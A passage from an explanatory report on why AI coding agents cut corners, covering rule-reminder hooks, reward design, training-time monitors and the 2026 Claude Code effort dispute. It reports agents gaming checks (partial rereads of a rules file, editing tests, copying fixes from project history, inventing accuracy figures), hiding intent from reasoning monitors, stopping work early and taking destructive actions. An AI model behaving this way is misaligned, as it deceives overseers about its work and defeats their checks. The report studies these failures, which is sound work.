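| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% |

Eight combinations passed more than half the checks without further constraints, and their scores fell by an average of 30 points with all three constraints. GPT-5.2 did better with three constraints than with two, so adding constraints does not always make the task harder.

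The agents mostly followed the rules but produced programs that did not work, though secondary accounts sometimes describe this result as agents discarding their instructions. A program that broke a rule scored zero, but even without that penalty the average loss was 28 points. Of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 194 failed runs with Mini-SWE-Agent, only 1.0% failed mainly because the agent had broken a rule. Far more had logic errors, such as database queries that returned the wrong records. Rules that named a database caused the largest losses, averaging 19.3 points for PostgreSQL and 14.3 for SQLite.

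The study is therefore good evidence that constraints make programming harder for these models, which are now several releases old. It does not explain why an agent that followed the locale rule early in a session breaks it later.

### Reminders

If a rule weakens with distance, repeating it should help. In SEQUOR, compliance recovers after each new rule, which supports this, and Gamage reports that restating the rules before compliance drops restores it. In both cases, the text of the rule entered the conversation directly.

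A reminder that depends on the agent's cooperation is less reliable. *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a programmer's post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hook that occasionally ordered Claude to reread a file of coding rules. Claude had to open the file before doing anything else and then write "I reread CLAUDE2.md". It did both, but it used an option to read only part of the file. Over seven reminders it read 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines, and at least once it broke a rule from the part it had skipped.

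According to the programmer, the partial reads began after the hook fired twice in quick succession, when Claude had just read the whole file. Skipping a second reading then was sensible, but Claude kept reading only part of the file later. This became a shortcut, since the visible check was whether Claude had the right file and the right sentence.

This is one user's account of one conversation, with no comparison session that lacked the reminder. Commenters disagreed about whether the behaviour was a fault, and one argued that an agent has good reason to give little weight to unexplained commands in capital letters. The programmer responded by forbidding partial reads, explaining the purpose of the hook and having Claude grade its own compliance, but reports no results from these changes. It would be simpler for the hook to insert the rules directly into the conversation, so that the agent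 cannot choose how much of them to read.

### Automatic checks

A check that runs outside the model works even if the rule has left the context. The shop could run this script along with its tests:

```bash
# Fail if a locale code appears outside config.py
if grep -rnE "[\"'][a-z]{2}[_-][A-Z]{2}[\"']" \
    --include="*.py" --exclude="config.py" .; then
  exit 1
fi
```

An automatic check would find `"de_DE"` in the invoices and `"de-DE"` in the refunds, and show the agent both lines. McMillan recommends hooks and linters for this but did not test them. The StaminaBench experiments suggest that automatic feedback helps, although their tests checked behaviour, not coding rules.

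*TreeCoder* (2025) compares written and enforced rules more directly. Its software enforces rules while a model generates code, such as requiring the code to be valid or to contain no comments. Models often ignored the same kinds of rule when they appeared only in the prompt. In one test, enforcement raised the share of usable code from almost nothing to more than half. That test used small models, with about seven billion parameters. Current coding agents follow written rules much better, so enforcement probably helps them less.

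Many rules are also hard to check. Voria and colleagues produced accepted checking scripts for only 4,123 of 14,902 candidate instructions (28%), and their manual check suggests that almost three in ten of those scripts were wrong. Some instructions are too vague to check. Others, such as "run the linter", leave no trace in the finished files, although a hook that watches the agent's commands could check them.

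A check can also create problems. If the instruction file forbids edits to `config.py` and the script rejects locale codes everywhere else, an agent that needs a new code cannot satisfy both, and it may look for a way around the script. For example, it could replace the comparison in the invoice code with `config.LOCALE.startswith("de")`. The script would not flag this, but the German case would still be written into the invoice code, and refunds would still be wrong.

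## Whether training rewards teach shortcuts

An agent that gets around a check instead of satisfying it may be repeating something that was rewarded in training. Developers commonly train coding models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. On coding tasks, the score is often 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails, so a shortcut that passes the tests gets the same score as a proper repair.

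### What a pass-or-fail reward favours

Suppose that honest attempts at a certain kind of bug pass the tests 60% of the time. Shortcuts pass the visible tests 95% of the time, but held-out tests or a reviewer catch some of them. If q is the probability of catching a shortcut that has passed, and a caught shortcut scores 0, the average rewards are:

```text
honest attempt = 0.60
shortcut       = 0.95 × (1 − q)
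```

The two are equal when q = 1 − 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.37. A developer who catches less than 37% of the shortcuts is rewarding them more than honest work. The threshold depends heavily on how hard the task is:

| Honest attempts that pass | Shortcuts the developer must catch |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 60% | 37% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 0% | 100% |

Penalizing a caught shortcut with a score of −1 instead of 0 helps by lowering the threshold in the 60% case to about 18%. Without the penalty, trying a shortcut can raise a stuck agent's score but not lower it, because an attempt that ends with an honest "I could not fix this" normally scores 0 too.

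Training can make shortcuts more common even if the model never calculates their benefit. Many training procedures compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the ones that score above the group's average. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, and a group of ten contains eight honest attempts, five of which pass, and two shortcuts that pass undetected, the average score is 0.7. Each shortcut is 0.3 above that average and the honest attempts are on average 0.075 below it, so the next round will contain more shortcuts. If none of the ten attempts had been a shortcut, there would have been no shortcut to reinforce, so this kind of training can make shortcuts more common only after the model has started taking them for some other reason.

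### Why repairing an unrelated bug earns nothing

The same reasoning applies to existing bugs. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts a bug report as resolved only if every test for that task passes. At least one of these tests failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it. The median task has 51 other tests that check whether the rest of the program still works. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix and a fix that breaks something else therefore both count as failures.

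If the shop were a task of this kind, the order test would be the target, and the tests for English prices would check that existing behaviour still works. The tax test fails both before and after the developers repair the parser, so it belongs to neither group. Correcting the tax rate therefore can't raise the score, but it can lower it. For example, an old test of the printed invoice might expect 16% tax and pass today. An agent that corrected the rate would break that test and score 0 for the whole task, even if it had repaired the parser. If extra repairs had such side effects 2% of the time, the success rate of an agent that otherwise succeeds on 60% of tasks would drop slightly, to 58.8%.

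Reporting the tax failure in the closing message earns no reward either, because test-based rewards depend only on the final state of the project, as *The Verification Horizon* points out.

The rule does discourage some shortcuts. A patch that corrects only the invoices would fail a held-out refund test, and careless edits can fail the 51 other tests. But the same paper acknowledges that a workaround that hides the symptom earns the same pass-or-fail reward as a repair of the cause when no test exposes the difference.

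SWE-bench is a benchmark, so the argument applies to a given model only if its training used similar scoring. This is often hard to check because AI developers rarely publish their full reward rules. Alibaba's Qwen team, which wrote *The Verification Horizon*, uses similar scoring. It turns GitHub pull requests into training tasks, each with a script that must fail on the old code and pass on the project developers' fix. The reward depends on whether the model's code passes the script.

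### What happened in Qwen's training

The Qwen team had already closed some obvious loopholes. It removed later commits from each project's history, because they could contain the fix, and cut off the network for tasks that did not need it. It then reviewed how a model called Qwen-Turbo behaved on the training tasks, where it passed 60.0% of the time:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
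|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Choosing a patch by reasoning about the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the test settings or environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

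Fitting code to the visible tests was the most common behaviour, yet those attempts passed less often than average. Tests may still reward it, because the model may have done it mostly on hard tasks, where an honest attempt would have passed even less often. The table can't rule this out because it doesn't compare attempts at the same task, as training does. The category is also broad and includes behaviour much milder than returning a stored answer. In the team's example, the model added a branch for a library's default settings because the visible tests used them.

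Attempts that retrieved a solution did score higher than average. Putting 60.0% and 72.3% into the formula gives a threshold of about 17%, so if fewer than one in six of these attempts were caught, they would still earn more reward on average than a typical attempt. The same caution about task difficulty applies.

To reduce this behaviour, the team added a monitor to the training. It examined each attempt's commands, network use, opened files and final patch, and lowered the reward when it recognised a suspicious pattern, such as a search for the original pull request. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent looked through new attempts for shortcuts that the monitor didn't know about and added them to its list. These are the averages across three versions of SWE-bench, with and without the monitor during training:

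| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed, total | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Suspicious behaviour, passed or not | 37.8% | 1.3% |

The unmonitored model passed more tests in total, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen it. Late in training, its pass rate stayed high while its share of clean solutions fell sharply. The shortcuts nearly disappeared when the reward changed, which is good evidence that the reward affected the behaviour.

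But the team used the same monitor to penalise shortcuts and to count them, so if a model learned a shortcut that wasn't on the list, the count would not include it. The patterns the paper describes also mostly involve looking up fixes, so the result provides little evidence about hard-coded values or symptom patches.

Faulty training tasks can also favor shortcuts. One task's full description was "do-while loop", but its tests also required several operators it never mentioned. Another task's test required a misspelled output message. An honest agent would almost never pass these tests, so such tasks belong in the bottom row of the threshold table, where any undetected shortcut benefits the agent. When the team trained a model on tasks that had passed a quality filter, it did better on two of three benchmarks and about equally well on the third.

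### Penalties that teach concealment

A penalty can also make shortcuts harder to detect. OpenAI studied this in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (March 2025). According to the summary in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught far more hacks in coding tasks than one that saw only its actions. When the researchers trained the model against the monitor that read its reasoning, it learned to hide its intent, so the penalty lowered q in the formula.

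Anthropic later found that a model can take its grader into account without writing about it. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes coding exercises from training in which another model graded part of the work. Anthropic judged some groups of exercises to be at high risk of "grader hacking", or exploiting the grading model for a higher reward. To look for signs of this, the researchers used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short text descriptions. They sampled 50 points in each episode and had Claude judge whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader.

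In the high-risk exercises, about 24% of episodes showed such awareness, and about 6% showed the exploitative kind, where the model was working out how to satisfy the grader. In the low-risk exercises, the figures were about 3% and 0.5%. Awareness in the high-risk exercises increased during training. A monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

Anthropic then suppressed the internal activity associated with graders. This made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, praise its own conduct or declare that it had followed the instructions. Its reward also fell, but it solved the tasks in largely the same way. The experiment shows that training had taught the model to present its work in ways that graders rewarded, which may help to explain misleading closing messages. It does not show that training taught the model to write worse code.

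The measurements come from a different version of the model, and the autoencoder sometimes produces made-up details, although a second method gave broadly similar results. Awareness was much lower in real use inside Anthropic than in the high-risk exercises. A separate review of several hundred thousand training transcripts found behaviour closer to a coding shortcut, in which the model chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. Anthropic does not report how often this happened.

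### Imitation of human code

Human programmers also catch every exception and ignore it, skip inconvenient tests and write magic strings. Parris's scanner found likely concealed failures in human-written files, though fewer than in AI-written ones. A model trained on such code may write `except Exception: pass` because that line often appears in similar places, even if it was never rewarded for passing tests.

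Imitation is a weaker explanation when models that learned from the same text behave differently. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining data, the large body of text and code that a model learns from first. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from example answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. The tasks were multi-step jobs such as cleaning data or speeding up a program, and all could be solved honestly. V3 exploited a loophole in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

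In one of these tasks, the agent had to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. R1-Zero read the checking script, which never opened the model file, and then submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

The comparison suggests that imitation of pretraining data is not the whole explanation, but it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Training on example answers may have removed bad habits from V3 that R1-Zero kept, in which case the difference would come from R1-Zero's lack of that training. Thaman accordingly calls the comparison observational. The large difference between the models is also more credible than the exact rates. The paper describes ten instances of each type of task, with six scored steps each, so a single exploit among those 60 steps would give a rate of 1.7%, but it reports rates as low as 0.4% for V3 on one type.

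Thaman's other results show that reinforcement learning does not always produce shortcuts. Thaman describes the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 as including reinforcement learning, yet neither model exploited any loopholes on the standard tasks. On harder versions with the same loopholes, their exploit rates were 1.8% and 1.2%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones. The threshold table predicts this pattern, because shortcuts become more rewarding relative to honest work as the chance of honest success falls. But the same pattern would appear if agents took shortcuts whenever they got stuck, however they had learned to do so.

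Measuring one model before and after training avoids the problem of comparing different models. *Countdown-Code* (2026) does this with small models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems:

| Model | Before training | After imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

Between the two measurements of how often answers exploited the tests, the models learned from synthetic examples and then went through reinforcement learning, so either stage could have contributed to the change. The effect of the second stage is clearer for Qwen3-8B, which exploited the tests in 3% of its answers after the synthetic examples and 17% after reinforcement learning.

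The paper suggests that pretraining focused on code makes a model more prone to exploiting tests, but the difference between 41% and 38% is weak support for that. The overall results are consistent with models first learning shortcuts by imitation and rewards then making those shortcuts more common.

### What a controlled comparison would require

A proper test of whether rewards teach shortcuts would compare three copies of one model. Two would train on the same coding tasks for the same number of steps, one with tests that have loopholes and the other with those loopholes closed. The third would get no further training. The researchers would then give all three the same new tasks, including some without tests, and count hard-coded answers, silenced errors, fixes that treat only the symptom, and unreported bugs. If only the copy trained with loopholes had more of these problems than the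 untrained copy, the reward would be the cause.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) starts with two small models from late 2024, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, because most major model families have since added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A newer model might already have learned to exploit tests, and its earlier training could hide or exaggerate the effect of the experiment.

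*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains four small models on 1,461 programming problems and rewards them with a leaky grader. A strict grader checks the same answers but doesn't affect the reward, so answers that pass only the leaky grader reveal the hacking. To isolate the effect of the leak, the researchers would also need to train copies of the models using rewards from the strict grader.

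No published experiment appears to have all of these parts. An experiment by Khursheed and colleagues has two of them, a model before any further training and the same model after training on coding tasks whose tests it could exploit. The model was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. On ImpossibleBench's impossible tasks based on LiveCodeBench, its hack rate was 3% before this training and 38% after.

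Some copies of the model had first learned a short set of written rules, including never to game an evaluation, but they still learned to hack. Rewarding them for following the rules during the same training did not reduce the hacking. That reward came from single-question chats, and what the model learned there apparently did not carry over to agentic coding. On impossible SWE-bench tasks, monitoring models also caught a smaller share of these copies' hacks than of the original model's.

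The experiment used one fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, which had probably been through reinforcement learning before. Every task in the exploitable training had a loophole, whereas a developer's real training would presumably mix sound and faulty tasks. No copy was trained on the same tasks with the loopholes closed, so the experiment alone cannot show how much of the rise from 3% to 38% came from the loopholes and how much from more training on code. Together with the Qwen results, it is still good evidence that exploitable rewards can teach a model to exploit tests, but it does not show how much of the behaviour of current commercial agents comes from such rewards.

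### Shortcuts where no test rewards them

Agents also take shortcuts on work without tests, so rewards for passing tests probably don't explain every shortcut. In one case Anthropic describes, Mythos 5 was supposed to search a knowledge base exhaustively for a survey, but it made one search, declared that there were no relevant papers and stopped. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned a nearly exhausted token budget, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. People who tried the model before its release also complained that it stopped complex tasks early for unclear reasons. Pressure to save computation is one possible cause.

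Training rewards could explain shortcuts in untested work if habits learned on tested work carry over to it. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, the habit carried over only to a limited extent. The original model's hack rate rose steeply on short programming problems, but only slightly on impossible SWE-bench tasks and on writing tasks with obvious loopholes in their grading. Commercial models train on a much wider range of tasks, which could produce broader habits, but the experiment gives little reason to assume that a model that learns to game tests will also stop searches early.

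A model that learns to exploit its rewards can also begin to misbehave in more serious ways, but this does not always happen. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, from November 2025, studied a model that learned to exploit its rewards in coding environments. According to Thaman's summary, in some evaluations the model also engaged in sabotage and pretended to share its developers' aims, among other bad behaviour, and some countermeasures reduced this. Khursheed and colleagues saw almost no such extreme behaviour after training that could be exploited, though harmful actions in simulated workplace scenarios became slightly more common. The two studies used different models and training.

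Another side effect, increased lying, is more relevant to false reports of finished work. On MASK, a test that pressures a model to say things it believes are false, one of the copies that had learned the written rules lied more after the exploitable training. Training on SWE-smith, a collection of bug-fixing tasks not deliberately made exploitable, also increased lying. If that result holds for larger models, rewarding code alone might make an agent's reports less honest even when the tests have no deliberate loopholes.

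Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on pre-existing bugs. Such an experiment could train two copies of a model on bug-fixing tasks that each include an unrelated failing test. One copy would get the usual reward, which ignores that test, while the other would also earn credit for repairing or reporting the failure. If only the first copy reported fewer failures after training than before, the scoring rule would be a cause of the neglect. If neither copy changed, it would be more likely that the model didn't notice the bug or had been told to keep changes small.

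## Whether too little reasoning causes shortcuts: the Claude Code dispute of 2026

After a model is trained and released, its developer can still change how much it reasons. Most current models write out some reasoning before they answer or use a tool, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much. More reasoning takes longer, and it costs more because developers charge by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. In spring 2026, some Claude Code users complained that the agent was taking shortcuts because Anthropic had cut its reasoning.

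They hypothesize that an agent that reasons less takes the easiest action available. In the shop, the failing test points to the invoices. An agent might edit the invoice code after a line or two of reasoning, but with more reasoning it might trace the wrong number back to `parse_price`, search for other callers and find that refunds use it too. If they are right, a user could prevent the symptom patch by changing a setting.

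But some shortcuts take thought to find. To special-case order A-1042, an agent has to notice that the test uses only that order. More reasoning could make this kind of shortcut more common.

### The analysis of 6,852 sessions

*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the best-known complaint to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who filed an analysis on GitHub in April. Ben Vanik published the same analysis under the name benvanik, along with the stop hook that fired 173 times. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis from 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The sessions date from 30 January to 1 April 2026 and cover four projects, largely systems programming such as graphics drivers.

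| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar | 24 Mar–1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |
| Edits to a file not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
| "Simplest" per 1,000 tool calls | 2.7 | – | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

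When the agent edited a file without reading it, it caused recognisable damage, such as inserting a new function between an existing function and the comment that described it.

The analysis treats the agent's use of the word "simplest" as a sign that it was trying to do the least work. In one two-hour period, the agent used the word six times while writing code that it later called "lazy and wrong". The count alone is weak evidence, because the simplest fix is sometimes the right one.

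The agent also stopped following parts of an instruction file of more than 5,000 words:

- It used abbreviated variable names such as `buf`, `len` and `cnt`.
- It broke the project's rules for how functions clean up after an error.
- It left comments about code that it had removed.
- It wrote remarks such as "Phase 2" and "will be completed later", which the file banned.

The analysis argues that these rules were still in the context window, but that the model no longer reasoned enough to check each edit against them. It gives no counts of the violations. Rerunning some of the edits at higher effort would have tested the argument.

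### Estimating reasoning that the logs no longer show

Claude Code stopped storing the text of the model's reasoning during the period. The share of reasoning blocks without text rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 58.4% on 8 March and 100% from 12 March. Each block still had a signature, a string of characters attached to the reasoning. In 7,146 blocks that had both, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971, so Claude could estimate the length of the missing text from the signature. Its hourly estimates all use about 0.38 characters of reasoning per character of signature, so a signature of 1,948 characters gives an estimate of 736.

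| Period | Estimated median reasoning (characters) |
|---|---|
| 30 January–8 February | 2,200 |
| Late February | 720 |
| 1–5 March | 560 |
| From 12 March | 600 |

Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the ratio still held once the logs no longer included the text. This does not affect the drop in February, because the logs still included the text then.

The later estimates don't fit the hypothesis well. Reasoning was slightly longer after 12 March than at the start of the month, yet the user interrupted the agent far more often and the agent read even fewer files per edit. Shorter reasoning might explain what went wrong in February, but unless the estimates are wrong, something else must have caused the further decline in March.

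### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on GitHub and copied the reply to the Hacker News discussion *Issue* on 6 April. He wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw, not the reasoning itself. Claude might have mistaken missing text for missing reasoning when it analysed the logs.

This objection does not explain the February drop, which came before Claude Code hid anything. Cherny accepted that two other changes would have affected the amount of reasoning. On 9 February, Opus 4.6 began using adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason instead of having a fixed budget. On 3 March, Claude Code lowered the default effort for Opus 4.6 to medium. Users could reverse both changes in their settings.

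Shortly before Cherny's reply appeared on the discussion page, the analysis's author, posting there as noxa, wrote that the problems occurred with maximum effort on and adaptive thinking off. If so, neither change explains them. But noxa was describing roughly the past month, and adaptive thinking may still have been on in mid-February, when the agent began reading less. In the same comment, noxa wrote that the reasoning was about a tenth of its former depth, whereas the estimates in the analysis were about a quarter.

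Cherny, posting as bcherny, later provided better evidence for the hypothesis from five transcripts by another user, whose sessions had all run at high effort. The model had written no reasoning in the turns where it invented details, such as the version number of a payment service's interface, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns and suggested turning it off temporarily.

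Five transcripts that a user sent in as complaints are not enough to estimate how often this happens. The turns on which the model skipped its reasoning may also have differed in other ways. Still, the comparison is within the same sessions, so a different user, project or effort setting cannot explain the result. Another commenter on Hacker News, who already used high effort, reported that turning adaptive thinking off restored the earlier quality but used tokens 40% faster.

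### Anthropic's post-mortem

On 23 April, Anthropic published its own explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company blamed three changes to the product and said that the API, which gives developers direct access to the models, was unaffected.

| Change | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
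| Word limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic lowered the default effort level because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and was much faster on most tasks. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible.

The bug came from an attempt to save money and time when a user returned to an old session. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, but it kept doing so at every later turn. The agent kept its edits and the output of its commands but lost the reasons for them. In the shop, it might have realized that refunds also depend on `parse_price`, corrected the invoices first, and then had no record of why it should look at refunds.

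The word limit was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in the final message, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not say what that evaluation measured. A 100-word limit could also discourage an agent from reporting a failing test, which would make its message less honest without necessarily making its code worse.

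The post-mortem confirms that cutting or discarding reasoning can make an agent worse. It does not show whether the agent took more shortcuts, because it includes no count of them.

### The timelines do not match

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes the symptoms in the analysis as closely aligned with Anthropic's three causes. The weekly figures do not bear this out:

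| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Change that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | Logs begin on 30 January |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Reasoning text disappears completely |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug begins to discard reasoning |
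| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Even excluding the first few days, when the ratio was unusually high, about two-thirds of the fall came before 4 March. The bug overlaps only the last week of the logs. The word limit began two weeks after the logs end, so it cannot have caused any change found in the analysis, although news accounts often present it as a partial cause.

Adaptive thinking fits the dates better. The ratio nearly halved in the week after adaptive thinking became the default, and the estimated length of the reasoning fell by two-thirds in the same month. But Anthropic's post-mortem does not list adaptive thinking as a cause. It also arrived with Opus 4.6, and a new model may read fewer files for reasons unrelated to how long it reasons. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run Opus 4.6 on the same tasks with adaptive thinking on and off.

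### What else changed in those two months

The user also began running more sessions at once. In February, they ran one to three at a time. In early March, they moved to five to ten or more, spread over ten projects. They sent about as many prompts in March (5,701) as in February (5,608), so each session probably got less guidance. An agent working alone for half an hour has more chances to go wrong than one whose user corrects it every few minutes.

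The size of this increase is uncertain. The analysis's count of 1,498 requests to the model in February must be too low, because each of the 5,608 prompts needs at least one request. Claude had also deleted many of the January logs, so there is little data for the "good" period. The 72 unread edits in that period were 6.2% of the total, which implies about 1,160 edits, compared with almost 15,000 between 8 and 23 March. A few days of unusual work, such as exploring a new part of the code, could have raised the early ratio considerably.

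About a quarter of the March requests came from subagents, which a main agent launches to do part of its work. If a subagent reads a file and passes on a summary, the main agent can edit that file without having opened it. Depending on how Claude counted, a subagent may therefore have read the file before some of the edits counted as unread.

A commenter on Hacker News suggested that the code itself had become unmanageable because the user had merged 191,000 lines in one weekend. That could explain an increase in mistakes, but a larger and messier project should require more reading, not less.

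Claude wrote the analysis about its own behaviour, for a user who was already convinced that Claude had got worse, and the text ends with a plea to "give me back my ability to think". Some of the analysis's conclusions contradict its own tables. For example, it names 5 p.m. as the hour with the shortest reasoning, at 423 characters, but its table shows 373 at 7 p.m. from a larger sample. Anyone with the logs can easily recompute the counts of reads and edits. Claude's explanation of why those counts changed deserves much less trust, because a model has no special access to how much reasoning its settings allow.

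The fall in reads per edit was probably real for this user. Other users reported similar trouble, including a Microsoft researcher, quoted by Nolan, who had set effort to the maximum. Some heavy users noticed no such trouble, including some who split work into small steps and had the agent research and plan before editing. The logs cannot show whether shorter reasoning caused the fall, because the model, the workload and the amount of supervision changed at about the same time.

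### Experiments that change only the effort

Later experiments avoid most of these problems by giving one model the same tasks at several effort levels, and some of their results support the hypothesis. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents had to improve the procedures for training AI models. At low effort they mostly adjusted budgets, logging and other settings, while at high effort they changed the objective or the learning rule. The mean score rose from 0.094 at the lowest effort level to 0.196 at the highest. The low-effort changes resemble a symptom patch, since the agents altered what was easy to change and left how the model learns alone.

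*Singularity-Bench* (2026) found early stopping in a current model. Claude Opus 5.5 had 12 hours to build software that runs a language model efficiently, and instructions to use all of them. Below maximum effort, it always stopped early:

| Effort | Hours worked |
|---|---|
| Low | 3.8 |
| Medium | 9.4 |
| High | 7.2 |
| Extra-high | 10.9 |

The runs that lasted longer produced better software. But the high-effort run stopped before the medium one, and with only one run per level, the order may be partly due to chance. GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, worked until minutes before the deadline at every level except extra-high, where it misread the time and stopped after 7.5 hours.

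Higher reasoning effort can also fail to improve results. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 7 of 47 game-development tasks at low effort, 19 at high and 18 at maximum. On the reverse-engineering tasks in *Reveree* (2026), where agents work out how a finished program functions, Claude Opus scored 0.517 at low effort, 0.483 at high and 0.448 at extra-high. These results measure success, so they don't show whether the failures were shortcuts. On FixedBench, raising the effort made no significant difference to unnecessary edits.

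#### More reasoning, more workarounds

The most detailed study, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), partly suggests the opposite. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of large programming tasks. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, an agent can find the developers' fix in the project's history. The researchers also made a corrected version that removes the history and blocks most of the internet.

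| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Read the existing fix in the history | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Tried to look up the answer online in the corrected version | 9.1% | 68.2% |

At extra-high effort, the model solved 77.3% of the tasks in the original version and 59.1% in the corrected one. Part of its score on the original version came from finding existing answers. A copied fix can still complete the request, so not all of these cases are shortcuts under the three conditions. But they show that a model with more room to reason may use it to look for a way around the problem.

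The same tendency appears in logic puzzles, in a form closer to special-casing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a general rule that explains why some trains go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". A model can pass a weak check by listing the eastbound trains by name. To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the answer again. GPT-5-mini gave 0 of these shortcut answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

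Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared effort levels in eight settings, including programming problems with one wrong test. Every model exploited its instructions more often at high effort than at low, though the difference was within the margin of error for three of the six. The two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, exploited them at least as often with no reasoning. The researchers had expected that reasoning might either lead a model to reconsider an impulsive exploit or help it plan a deliberate one. The Claude results suggest that both can happen in the same model. All these models are from 2025, so the pattern needs checking in current ones.

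These findings conflict less than they seem to. Reading another file or continuing to work takes extra steps, and an agent with little reasoning may stop before taking them. Special-casing a test or finding a hidden answer takes some planning. Too little reasoning is therefore a plausible cause of skipped research and early stopping, but a much less plausible cause of hard-coded answers. The hypothesis also fails in one simple case, where an agent did more work without reasoning. On easy command-line tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning level, Sun and colleagues found that the agent called the model an average of 21.5 times with reasoning turned off and 5.4 times at low effort.

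#### Longer reasoning is not always more checking

The Claude Code analysis measured reasoning in characters, which may be a poor measure of its quality. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, told models to think deeply about ordinary coding tasks. The models wrote 2.2 times as much reasoning, but typically considered no more hypotheses, gathered no more evidence and made no more checks. Effort settings may work better than a prompt. All eight models that Sun and colleagues studied did more checking at higher effort on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro tasks, both when the agent passed and when it failed.

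More checking did not always help. One task was to remove sensitive data from a project. At maximum effort, GLM-5.2 checked its work more but also rewrote the project's history and deleted a commit it should have kept. The lower-effort run passed. Each task was run only once at each effort level, so some reversals like this one are due to chance.

Instructions about when to stop can also matter. Weinberger and Hozez tested a prompt that asked for the smallest sufficient change and gave a rule for when to stop. It did no harm on clearly specified tasks. On an ambiguous task, the agent failed the hidden tests in three of five runs because it never opened the file that contained the requirements, compared with no failures in five runs under the normal prompt. Five runs are few, but the prompt caused the failure that the hypothesis describes.

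No published experiment appears to vary effort and count symptom patches, silenced errors and unreported bugs in ordinary maintenance work. An evaluator could run a small one on the shop by giving the agent the German price request 100 times at each effort level and recording whether it opened `parse_price`, which callers it corrected, and whether it reported the tax test.

### Whether cost is the reason

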